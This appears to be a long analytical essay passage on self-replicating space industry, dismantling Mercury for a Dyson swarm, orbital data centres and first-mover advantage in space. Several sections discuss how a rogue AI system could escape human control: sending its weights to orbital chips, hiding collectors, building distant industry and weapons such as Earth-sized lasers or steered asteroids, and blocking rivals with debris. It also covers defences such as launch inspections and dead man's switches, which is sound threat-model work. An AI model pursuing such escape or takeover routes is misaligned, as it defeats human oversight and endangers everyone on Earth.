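An agent with a large industry in space would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, because the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. An agent whose factories were all still on Earth would have to give up more to spare people. It would have to keep the factories' power use below 10,000 terawatts while it built the first ones elsewhere, and any delay would matter more if it had rivals. People would therefore be in the greatest danger during the few years when the industry was large enough to overheat the planet but most of its growth was still on Earth.

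## Self-replicating industry on other bodies of the solar system

Industry in space could grow without overheating Earth, but at first it would need rockets to bring its equipment. It would depend on these deliveries until it could make everything it needs from local material (100% closure).

The mathematician John von Neumann, who founded the theory of self-reproducing machines, imagined one floating in a sea of spare parts. It picks up parts one at a time, checks each against a list of instructions, joins the right ones together, and copies the instructions into the new machine. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) criticises this model because the machine doesn't have to make its own complicated parts. In the extreme case, a robot could count as self-reproducing if it only inserted a fuse into a robot that somebody else had built.

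### Why the last few per cent matter

An industry with 90% closure has to import one tonne for every ten tonnes it builds. Suppose a lunar factory starts at 100 tonnes and can build its own weight in new equipment each year, while rockets can land at most 1,000 tonnes of supplies a year.

| Closure | Years before launches limit growth | Size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 143,000 tonnes |
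| 99% | 10 | 1.1 million tonnes |
| 99.9% | 14 | 7.6 million tonnes |
| 100% | never | 105 million tonnes |

Once launches from Earth limit its growth, the industry adds the same tonnage every year instead of doubling. Either cutting imports to a tenth or having ten times as many rockets would allow only about three more doublings. Even if Earth doubled its launches every year, the industry in space would grow no faster than the rocket industry on Earth.

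Closure is the share of its own parts that an industry can make. Even as closure rises from 90% to 99.9%, whoever supplies the missing parts can stop the industry's growth by withholding them. This limit disappears only at 100%. If the missing parts are chips and AI systems already run the chip factories on Earth, people don't have that power.

### A factory that grows from a seed

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team spent ten weeks studying a lunar factory that could build copies of itself. The factory would grow from a 100-tonne "seed" landed on the Moon, with robots to mine the soil and pave the site, chemical plants to extract elements, and workshops to turn them into parts. The team assumed that the seed could make its own weight in equipment in one year of working time. If each factory built one copy of itself every working year, total output would reach 13 million tonnes a year after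 18 working years. If all the existing machines cooperated on each new one, it would reach 3.7 billion tonnes a year, which the team thought was roughly the output of all human industry.

The study's table lists those 18 working years as 36 calendar years, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and the Moon's nights last two weeks.

Earlier studies had estimated that factories in space could make 90 to 96% of what they needed by weight. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to supply its own materials. Supplying more than 90% of them took 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Supplying all of them took 45 kilograms for a factory designed to use only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 kilograms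 for one that used the 84 elements found in American industry. Designers could therefore make full self-supply much easier by avoiding rare elements, but the factory would have a narrower range of materials to work with.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello et al., 2016) proposes landing much less equipment and developing the industry over several generations until it reaches full closure. The first shipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people operate from Earth. These machines can't copy themselves, but they can build a cruder second generation from poor alloys that is 2.5 times as heavy for the same work. Each later generation is more advanced than the last. The share of electronics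 made on the Moon rises from 90% in the third generation to 100% in the sixth.

If every generation builds as fast as it can, people land 41 tonnes in total and end up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. In a slower version, they land only 12 tonnes and end up with 156 tonnes and 60 robots. The process takes about 20 years.

Electronics make up about 5% of the weight of the first shipment. At the same proportion, the 40,000-tonne industry would contain 2,000 tonnes of electronics, nearly 50 times the total mass landed under the plan. Metzger and colleagues put the cost of launching a kilogram into low orbit at $10,000, and assume that landing a kilogram on the Moon requires launching four kilograms into orbit. Shipping those electronics would therefore cost about $80 billion, and ten times as much once the industry had grown tenfold. Cheaper rockets would lower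 the cost, but it would still rise as the industry grew.

Metzger and colleagues propose making chips on the Moon. The third generation builds 80 tonnes of construction equipment, which the fourth uses to put up dust-free laboratories for lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because lithography machines are hard to build even on Earth, where chip-making relies on specialised suppliers and tacit knowledge. Metzger and colleagues expect that after a couple more decades of progress in robotics, robots will build these machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The plan requires less than a modern chip factory, however, since the first lunar chips could be much larger and slower than those from Earth.

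Printing speed is a more ordinary problem. Commercial 3D printers of the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at the lower speed each generation could take up to ten years to build the next. Metzger and colleagues think the rate must be at least four times higher, and suggest using the printers to make moulds and then casting most parts. They also state that a 300-kilogram printer working 70% of the time at 0.1 kilograms an hour would produce its own weight in about three months, but by these figures it would take almost six.

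The estimates leave out the cost of developing the technology and paying people on Earth to operate the robots. A later paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), puts the total cost of a lunar outpost and the industry's hardware at less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partner countries. Governments could afford that, but it is far more than the price of landing 12 tonnes.

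The remote operators are also a kind of import. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, which a skilled operator can work around, but the delay to the asteroid belt is far too long for remote control. The industry can't spread that far until its robots can work by themselves. Engineers who wrote before recent progress in AI thought that replacing the operators was the hardest part of closure. Advanced AI would do this, but it would not supply the chips.

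### A probe that can copy two thirds of itself

In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) ask how much of itself a small spacecraft could make with existing or near-term technology. Their probe weighs 70 kilograms and has 18 square metres of solar cells. A robotic arm scoops material from asteroids, taking metal powder from one type and a carbon-rich binder from another. The probe mixes them into a metal clay, prints structural parts from it, and assembles the parts with the same arm.

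The probe could make 47 of its 70 kilograms, which Borgue and Hein round to 70%. It would carry the other 23 kilograms for each copy from Earth, including the chips, sensors, wiring and solar cells. In principle a probe could print these too, but the printers that can make them weigh more than 100 kilograms, compared with five for the clay printer, so the probe would have to copy a much larger machine.

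Replication stops when the supplies from Earth run out. Each copy made in space needs 23 kilograms of them, just two kilograms less than the weight of a conventional probe without the mining and printing equipment. A million copies would therefore need 23,000 tonnes from Earth. Two thirds closure, meaning that two thirds of each copy is made in space, might be useful for a mission to many asteroids, but it is far too little for runaway growth.

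### Thirty-five doublings to the whole Sun

An industry that did reach full closure would have a lot of room to grow. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's output. Waste heat endangers life on Earth at 10,000 terawatts (10¹⁶ watts). Growing from that level to the Sun's full output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts would take about 35 doublings, which is 35 years at one doubling a year or about three years at one a month.

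Metzger and colleagues suppose that after the fifth generation, their industry's energy use triples every year as the industry spreads to the asteroids. The fifth generation uses only about a hundred-thousandth as much energy as the United States, but at that rate the industry would pass the United States after 11 years. If its energy use somehow kept tripling, the industry would use the Sun's entire output after about 40 years.

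To collect that much sunlight, an industry would need a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. The collectors don't have to support one another's weight, so they can be thin and made of ordinary materials, but the swarm needs enough of them to surround the Sun.

### Dismantling Mercury

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how Mercury could be taken apart to build a Dyson swarm, a large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The swarm would power the launch of probes to other galaxies. The paper is mainly about why nobody has seen any sign of aliens.

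Half of Mercury's mass would provide enough material for the swarm. Spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres, it comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to half a millimetre of iron. Most of the swarm would be much thinner mirrors on a light frame, focusing sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. The difficulty is lifting the material, because pulling all of Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, equal to the Sun's entire output for 79 minutes, and the project begins with a single square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.

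Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

1. A third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors ends up as usable power on Mercury, after conversion and transmission.
2. The first power source is a one-square-kilometre array on the surface.
3. A tenth of the power throws material into space, for example with mass drivers, which are long electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes on processing the material or is lost.
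4. Turning the material into collectors and putting them into the right orbits takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

The collectors send power back to Mercury, where it is used to lift material for more collectors. Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages about 9,000 watts per square metre, of which about 300 go into lifting. Lifting a kilogram takes nine megajoules, so one square metre of collector lifts just over a tonne of rock a year. Half of that rock is usable, enough for about 135 more square metres of collector. With a return that high, the five-year wait limits the project, rather than the energy supply.

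On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass would leave in the last four years. The final collectors would reach their orbits about five years later.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the timetable only for a five-year build time. A simple way to test other values is to let A be the area of collectors in service and τ the build time in years, so that

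dA/dt = 135 × A(t − τ).

The area grows in proportion to what it was τ years ago, because today's new collectors come from material that the earlier ones lifted.

| Build time | Time to dismantle Mercury | Eventual doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 20 years | 5 months |
| 5 years | 35 years | 8.5 months |
| 10 years | 62 years | 15 months |

This simplified version gives 35 years, compared with 31 in Armstrong and Sandberg's own model, so the table is better for comparing build times than for predicting dates. Halving the build time shortens the total by about 15 years, and doubling it adds about 27. Cutting the energy available for lifting to a tenth adds about 23 years, less than doubling the build time does.

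The result depends heavily on the fourth assumption, which keeps the build time at five years however much material arrives. If nearly all of Mercury leaves in four years, factories have to receive more than two trillion tonnes every second. That is several hundred times the NASA team's estimate of what all human industry produced in a year. The model leaves out factories and mass drivers, which would have to multiply as fast as the collectors, doubling every eight or nine months by the end. This pace is not absurd, since it is close to the seven months that Binder calculated for an automated economy on Earth without equipment for human workers. But it requires full closure on a planet where nobody has landed anything, and where some elements that industry uses may be scarce.

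Heat is another difficulty. If the mass drivers lost 1% of their energy to the ground as heat during the last four years, and the surface had to radiate it away, Mercury would reach about 2,100°C, which is above the melting point of iron. The departing material could carry the heat away instead, since the same energy spread through all of it would warm it by only about 100°C. The mass drivers would then have to transfer nearly all of their waste heat to that material. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention the problem of cooling Mercury's core, and suggest that the project might use the core's heat for power.

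A complete swarm would surround the Sun inside Earth's orbit and leave Earth in the dark unless its operators kept a gap open. They would lose about 0.0014% of the sunlight through a gap wide enough to leave the whole Sun visible from Earth. On the five-year timetable, nearly all the darkening would come after Mercury had been irreversibly dismantled. The collectors in service would cover less than 1% of the Sun when the last of the planet was lifted, and all of it five years later. Astronomers would almost certainly notice the collectors much earlier, because ten years before Mercury disappeared they would already cover about 80 times the area of Earth's disc.

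### How hard the technology would be to develop

The 31 years begin when the first automated mine on Mercury is ready to run, and exclude the time needed to invent the technology. Armstrong and Sandberg do not estimate when the mine will be ready. They consider it plausible that people will have self-replicating machines and AI "over the next few millennia", and that a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury, at great expense.

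In a July 2026 article, Epoch AI argues that hardly anybody debating AI and future technology tries to estimate how hard the technology is to develop. It quotes Cotra's expectation that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would, within a year or two, probably develop technologies such as spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI accepts that AI could become vastly more capable soon after it automates AI research, but argues that getting from brilliant AI researchers to a working spacecraft depends on how hard the spacecraft is to develop.

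Epoch AI proposes estimating how long AI workers would take to develop a particular technology, or what resources they would need. Researchers would first choose one technology and define it precisely. Before making the estimate, they would also state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they can control.

Epoch AI praises Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury paper as a striking piece of exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics allows before anyone can build it. But the paper makes no explicit assumptions about AI, and the only public example Epoch AI could find that does is Binder's design for fast-growing solar power. Epoch AI's summary of the Mercury paper also confuses the time needed for construction with the time needed to invent the technology. It says the paper argues that humanity could launch the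 project "within decades", but that is true only of the construction, and the paper allows millennia for developing the technology.

Epoch AI cites two predictions in response to the objection that nobody can predict technology so far ahead. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they succeeded. They also illustrate the gap it complains about between predicting what is possible and predicting when it will happen. Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that a rocket could reach space, but not that this would take four decades.

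Another objection is that a superintelligence might do things no human can foresee. Epoch AI suggests first considering a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. If they could not, smarter AIs might still find a way that these had missed, but the exercise would show which abilities the disagreement depends on.

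For Mercury, the estimate would depend heavily on how many tests have to happen there in sequence. If engineers needed ten rounds, each based on the results of the one before and each taking two years including the flight, development would last 20 years, more than half as long as the dismantling. A million extra AI researchers could design each round in an afternoon, but the flight would take just as long. They might save more time by simulating Mercury well enough to need only three rounds.

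### Computers in orbit and factories on the Moon

Computing has moved faster than any other part of space industry, because solar power in orbit lets AI companies avoid crowded electricity grids and local opposition. The start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, into orbit in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it. Google followed in late 2026 with a refrigerator-sized satellite, the first orbital test for its Project Suncatcher. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that the satellite carries four of Google's AI chips, with about the computing power of one server. The chips can run for about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool.

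Cooling is hard in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, cites 13,000 square feet of panel per megawatt of computing. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre, the size of a large campus on Earth, would need about 1.2 square kilometres of panel.

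The plans are much bigger than the tests. On 25 November the American government gave SpaceX permission to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites (AFP, 2026, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*). When SpaceX applied in January, there were fewer than 17,000 satellites in orbit. On 1 December Nvidia announced a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). It will go into SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Google has booked a heavy rocket from Blue Origin for more Suncatcher satellites (Jewett, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). The start-up Orbital plans its first test for April 2027.

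Launching a million satellites takes rockets as well as permission. On 15 November a Vulcan rocket failed and destroyed 40 of Amazon's satellites, and Vulcan launches may not resume for months. SpaceX had also paused its Falcon 9 launches from Florida for at least six weeks. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has claimed that AI computing could be cheaper in space than on the ground within three years. Critics quoted in TelecomTV's *Orbital unveils plan to trial space datacentres* call this optimistic.

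Even the full million satellites would be a small industry compared with a Dyson swarm. If each ran on 100 kilowatts, an assumed figure, together they would use 0.1 terawatts, about half a per cent of the world's present energy use. They would also have no closure, because every chip, panel and radiator would come from a factory on Earth. Satellites like these can free an AI system from the electricity grid, but they leave it just as dependent on rockets and chip makers.

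Nobody has yet built a factory on the Moon. When Metzger and colleagues wrote their paper, NASA had built only basic systems for extracting oxygen from soil, which it had field-tested on a volcano in Hawaii. The International Space Station has had a 3D printer for plastic parts since 2016, and two spacecraft, Hayabusa 2 and OSIRIS-REx, have collected material from asteroids. But Borgue and Hein found that, as of 2020, the companies hoping to mine asteroids had not fully developed equipment that could work in space, let alone tested it there. An industry that makes its own chips from lunar soil would require several more inventions beyond such equipment.

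## Whether the first actor to expand into space could be stopped

Once an industry in space reaches full closure, meaning it can make everything it needs, people on Earth can no longer stop its growth by withholding supplies. Some writers conclude that whoever starts such an industry first, whether an AI system or a state that commands one, will gain a lead nobody can reverse.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the industrial explosion estimates, asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. He gives one argument based on accelerating growth and another based on unclaimed resources in space. He calls his conclusions tentative and does not consider whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

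### How a majority could outgrow everyone else

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same factor. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do both mental and physical work, because an economy could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth by much. If he is right, an economy's growth rate rises with its size, and he illustrates this with the curve

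Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the pace. On this curve, an economy that is 50% larger also grows 50% faster, so the gap widens. The curve can hold only until growth meets a physical limit.

The table applies the formula to a world of two blocs that don't trade or share technology. It shows the larger bloc's share of world output after it has grown.

| Growth of the larger bloc | Starting from 51% | Starting from 60% | Starting from 70% |
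|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 58% | 86% | 93% |
| 100-fold | 84% | 98% | 99.3% |
| 1,000-fold | 98% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

A bloc needs to start with more than half of world output because the rest of the world can trade. The United States produces about a quarter. If the other three quarters of the world traded among themselves, they would be the larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson thinks that a lead in AI could lift the United States above half, as the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output eightfold. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of world output, close to Davidson's figure of 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

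No country can make everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still produce most of the world's output, and an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in less than two years. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms. But his example assumes that every country loses the same share of its output, and a bloc that included the main chip makers would probably lose less than one that didn't.

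The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads. Copying is easier than inventing, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. To stop the spread, a government would have to prevent its own companies from selling their best products abroad, even though the sales would make the country richer. If several American AI companies competed to advise German factories, for example, many of the first advanced robots would be in Germany, building more robots there. Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely version of this is that the United States and its allies extend their restrictions on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

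One reply is that human engineers would copy products at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times as fast as normal, a product that took rivals a year to copy would be a century out of date by the time they finished. This is a good reply if no rival has superhuman AI. But rivals with nearly as good AI could also copy faster, so the outcome depends on how far ahead the leader's AI is and for how long.

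A majority might also hesitate to leave a minority behind because doing so would set a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this concern would stop a single country, because its government could prevent part of it from breaking away.

The objections about the spread of technology and precedent have less force against a single AI system, which has no competing companies inside it and no voters to object. Davidson similarly argues that a company with a monopoly on the best AI would find it easier than a country to refuse trades that helped its rivals. But the company would start with very little physical capital. If it acquired $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before rivals caught up in AI, it would need to double that capital every month to overtake the $400 trillion that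 everyone else owned. Davidson would bet against such fast growth immediately after AI reached human level, though he later added that it was more plausible after an intelligence explosion.

### What space adds to a lead

An actor that controlled most of the Sun's energy would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. Davidson argues that a country could use a temporary lead to take unclaimed resources. Suppose better technology had given one country 90% of world output. Technology would eventually reach its limits, other countries would catch up, and the lead would shrink. If the country claimed 90% of the Solar System's resources before that happened, it could keep its lead even after its rivals had equally good technology.

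Expanding into space would then secure an existing lead. It would create one only if there were a winner-takes-all effect, in which a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the resources rather than 60%. Davidson finds this plausible but leaves the question open. Countries that expected this would have a strong reason to resist, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their independence.

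### What a year's head start is worth

Growth rates alone could produce a winner-takes-all effect. Suppose two actors land identical self-replicating factories one year apart, and both industries double every T years. The earlier industry is then 2^(1/T) times as large as the later one, and the ratio stays the same while both keep growing at that rate. The last column shows how much the earlier actor would end up with if both kept what they had claimed and grew until nothing was left to claim.

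| Doubling time | Size of the lead | Earlier actor's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 6 months | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 months | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 to 1 | 99.98% |

NASA's lunar factory was to grow from a seed of 100 tonnes. To match it immediately, a rival arriving a year later would have to land 200 tonnes if the factory's mass doubled every year, or about 410,000 tonnes if it doubled every month.

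If industry in space doubled every month, a small actor that started a year early could beat a much richer one. Even if the richer actor landed a seed 100 times as large, the early starter would be ahead by 41 to 1. With yearly doubling, it would be behind by 50 to 1. Expanding into space could therefore create a lead as well as secure one, if industry there doubled much faster than rivals could respond. Binder's estimates of the doubling time for a fully automated economy on Earth are mostly between seven months and a little over two years. With seeds of equal size, those imply that a year's head start would give a lead of about three to one at most, which would be a serious but not hopeless disadvantage for the rival.

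An actor that started a year late might have better machines, having watched the first ones at work. If its doubling time were 10% shorter, it would catch up nine years after it started, whether the first actor's doubling time was a year or a month. An industry that began with one megawatt of power would need about 68 doublings to use the Sun's whole output. At one doubling a year, that would take about 68 years, which leaves plenty of time to catch up. At one a month, the first actor would be using the Sun's whole output in less than six years, before the late starter could catch up.

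### Whether the contest would end on Earth

One model of competition for the long-term future has three stages at which a single actor could take control. The first is on Earth, through superintelligent AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody succeeds there, somebody might dominate the Solar System with a Dyson swarm. The last opportunity is to reach the rest of the galaxy first. The model includes a guess that the first stage determines about 70% of the long-term future, the second about 30%, and the third almost nothing.

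In the model's example of a second-stage takeover, an asteroid-mining company builds equipment in space, acquires claims to many asteroids, and then starts making solar collectors to power more mining. At growth rates based on the plan to dismantle Mercury, a rival that started four years after a $500 million project would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also shade rivals' collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun, up to the point where they would overheat.

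One objection is that accelerating growth might let one actor dominate Earth before anybody built much in space. The limits on Earth's energy use described earlier are consistent with this. A bloc that starts with 60% of world output reaches 98% after fewer than seven doublings, while world energy use could double about nine times before its waste heat caused a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. A bloc that starts with 51% would need about ten doublings, so it might have to expand into space before it dominated Earth.

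Another objection is that if a year's delay was decisive, all rivals with the technology would start as soon as they could. This is persuasive as long as they all understand what is at stake and have the resources to act. But a weaker state might put everything it had into space while stronger ones spent their resources competing on Earth, and an actor that developed the technology a year before anyone else would have a head start even if nobody hesitated.

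Secrecy could also cause a delay. A company could present its collectors as a power supply for ordinary mining, or build them on the far side of the Sun. The model's author gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then only briefly. Critics point out that inventing the necessary machines quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

Military planners also doubt that being first is always an advantage. New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain (RAND 2023)* (2023) summarises a RAND report that proposes comparing the result of moving first with that of waiting. The advantage of investing first can be temporary, because opponents adapt. In self-replicating industry, it would last if opponents needed many doubling times to adapt.

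### Defending Earth from Earth

A hostile AI system that had already left Earth might be beyond the reach of any defender who stayed behind. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, an essay its author describes as a quick draft, imagines several superintelligent systems, with the friendly ones controlled by governments, armies or companies that don't expand into space. A hostile system escapes and builds weapons from the resources it finds. It might build a laser with a beam wider than Earth, or steer a large space rock towards the planet. The essay concludes that, in general, defenders need enough resources to defeat any weapon an enemy could make from the resources the defenders leave unused.

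The conclusion follows if the hostile system can leave, survive and build such a weapon before anybody stops it. By a rough calculation, a base that started with one megawatt would have to double its power about 34 times to deliver the 22,000 terawatts that would warm Earth by about 12°C, even if its lasers wasted no power. Building the weapon would therefore take about 34 years at one doubling a year, or less than three years at one a month. A narrow beam aimed at cities could do terrible harm much earlier.

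Defenders would probably detect the industry long before it grew that large, because its machines have to radiate heat even if its thin collectors are hard to see edge-on. A one-megawatt base would be far harder to find, and finding it might not help if it looked like a legitimate mine. Defenders would need to know what the base was building and who controlled it, which would probably require inspections.

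Anyone trying to stop the first actor would have to reach its industry in time. A spacecraft can get to the Moon in about three days, but NASA's OSIRIS-REx took just over two years to reach its asteroid. An industry that doubled every year would grow fourfold during such a flight, and one that doubled every month would grow about 17-million-fold. An interceptor launched from Earth after the faster-growing industry was discovered would almost certainly be useless. An attack with an asteroid might also take months or years to arrive, giving defenders a chance to deflect it.

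An early base would be fragile if defenders could reach it. China already has interceptors and ground-based lasers that can attack satellites, according to *Conflict and Controversy in the Space Domain*. Weapons for use near Earth would not reach an asteroid, however. A commenter on the essay about defensive AI argued that a cheap projectile from Earth could wreck a huge, thin laser, so Earth would have the advantage until the industry in space became much more powerful. The essay's author tended to agree, but replied that a hostile AI could build its industry further out. The distance would protect the industry from attack, but sunlight in the middle of the asteroid belt is only about a seventh as strong as it is near Earth. The base would also have to make all its own parts, since nobody on Earth would knowingly send it more.

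Seizing existing satellites would be a poor substitute for an industry in space. *AI takeover using space assets* concludes that a superintelligence that controlled hundreds of commercial satellites could cause widespread disruption but could not hold lasting power with them alone. The satellites are vulnerable, and most essential services on the ground have backups.

Defenders confined to Earth could plausibly stop a slow-growing base on the Moon, but probably not a fast-growing one in the asteroid belt. They could improve their chances by keeping sensors and interceptors in space, which would not require an industry as large as the one they were trying to stop.

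### Controlling who can leave

It would be easier to stop a self-replicating factory before launch. The investment firm a16z counted only 14 organisations that launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, of which four were American, six Chinese and four from elsewhere. According to Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), launch sites are very hard to hide and easy to sabotage, and launch companies already inspect most payloads carefully. These checks would work best against a rogue AI system that needed someone else's rocket. A state could launch its own factory without outside inspection, and if it had nuclear weapons, attacking its launch site could start a catastrophic war.

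An AI system could also leave Earth without a rocket, by sending its weights by radio to chips already in orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that orbital data centres could compete on cost with those on the ground if launch prices fell to around $100 a kilogram and the hardware became somewhat lighter. Leicht's *Escape Velocity* warns that a government could not send troops into such a data centre or cut its power, and might have to choose between shooting down its own industry's satellites and hoping that the company obeyed a court order.

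Leicht wants governments to require remote shutdown controls on orbital data centres before launch. The strictest version would be a dead man's switch, which turns the chips off if they lose contact with the authorities. He also suggests that countries build more anti-satellite weapons to deter dangerous uses of AI in orbit, though he admits that such weapons are imprecise and could escalate a conflict. People who control launches would still have some power over an orbital data centre, because its operators would need to launch replacements for broken satellites.

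The first actor might try to stop others from following it into space by filling low orbits with debris. Forethought estimates that a rocket passing through these orbits today has about a one in two million chance of a mission-ending collision. If there were an average of ten such collisions per launch, it would take about 15,000 attempts to have an even chance of getting one rocket through. Forethought's study puts the debris needed for this at about 6,000 tons of millimetre-sized pellets, or roughly 40 flights of SpaceX's Starship. That figure is about ten times too low because of an error in converting kilograms into tons. The study's formula gives about 58,000 tonnes, which would take nearly 400 flights.

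Even the 58,000-tonne estimate assumes that every collision destroys the rocket, so better shielding could raise the amount of debris needed considerably. Other countries would surely notice hundreds of launches and try to stop them. They could also send up their own spacecraft while the route was open, and these would only have to delay the first actor, not match its industry. A base on the Moon could throw rock towards Earth with less energy, but the rock would take three to six months to settle into a low orbit, and nearly all of it would miss without steering. *Could space debris block access to outer space?* concludes that deliberate debris now seems much less important than it did before the investigation.

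### What space law leaves unsettled

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prevents any country from owning the Moon or an asteroid. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* quotes Article I, which calls space "the province of all mankind", and Article II, which rules out "national appropriation". Using or occupying a place does not give a state sovereignty over it. Daily Journal's *Space race 2.0* explains that Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and that Article IX requires them to consult one another about activities that might cause harmful interference. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not all weapons.

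The Outer Space Treaty is much less clear about whether anyone may take material from a place that nobody can own. American law allows companies to own and sell what they mine in space, but under other interpretations of the treaty, large-scale mining is a form of appropriation. If the American view prevails, a company could remove an entire asteroid piece by piece without claiming the asteroid. The treaty also sets no limit on how much sunlight an actor may collect. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* notes that it is still unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty.

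This matters more as companies become powerful in their own right. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) describes the firms leading the expansion into space as no longer merely contractors on state missions. Davies, Francois and Polanco, in *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*, point out that the treaty contains no rules on private security forces and makes governments, not companies, liable for damage. A company could therefore blockade a competitor, and its government would be liable for the damage.

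The Moon Agreement of 1979 proposed an international system for sharing lunar resources, but *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials* notes that no major spacefaring state has ratified it. Forethought suggests newer options, such as requiring many countries to approve large claims. The restrictions could take effect only when an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept a limit more readily before it affected them, but they would need to agree on how to measure the trigger. If the space economy doubled every month, it would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's to the same size in less than seven months. Pace (2023), in *Global Space Futures 2050*, thinks a new agreement between states is unlikely because relations with China and Russia are poor, though he notes that rivals agreed on several space treaties during the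 Cold War.

A space treaty would restrain states that valued their reputation or feared retaliation. But a state can leave the Outer Space Treaty a year after giving notice, so a government could withdraw lawfully before seizing resources. The notice would warn its rivals and give them a year to start expanding too. A rogue AI system would have no legal duty to give warning. The treaty would apply only to the states responsible for its spacecraft, and they might already have lost control of the system.

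## Probes sent to other stars

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material at its destination and sends them on. If an AI system launched one successfully, regaining control of every factory in the solar system would not undo the launch. Of the proposed points of no return, this one depends most directly on physics, because nothing sent after a probe can travel faster than light.

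### What a launch would take

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, dismantling Mercury provides the power to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. They assume that the replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself on arrival, weighs 30 grams. As evidence, they cite the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and uses sunlight to build a large structure that makes more acorns. The AI and its blueprints would add only a few grams if the probe stored them as densely as DNA stores information.

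Most of a probe's mass is the rocket that slows it down on arrival. A rocket has to carry its own fuel, so the mass needed rises steeply with speed. With a fusion rocket, a probe needs a total mass of 20 kilograms to stop a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light. It needs nearly 14 tonnes to stop the same payload from 80% of light speed, and more than a billion tonnes from 99%. An antimatter rocket would cut the mass needed at 99% to about three kilograms. A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun, accelerates the probe, so it needs no fuel to get up to speed.

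The table gives the four designs that Armstrong and Sandberg consider. The last column shows how long the whole launch would take if the swarm did nothing else.

| Rocket for slowing down | Mass at launch | Speed (% of light) | Energy of one probe | Galaxies within reach | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 4.9 × 10²⁰ J | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 9.0 × 10²⁰ J | 762 million | 6 hours |
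| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ J | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
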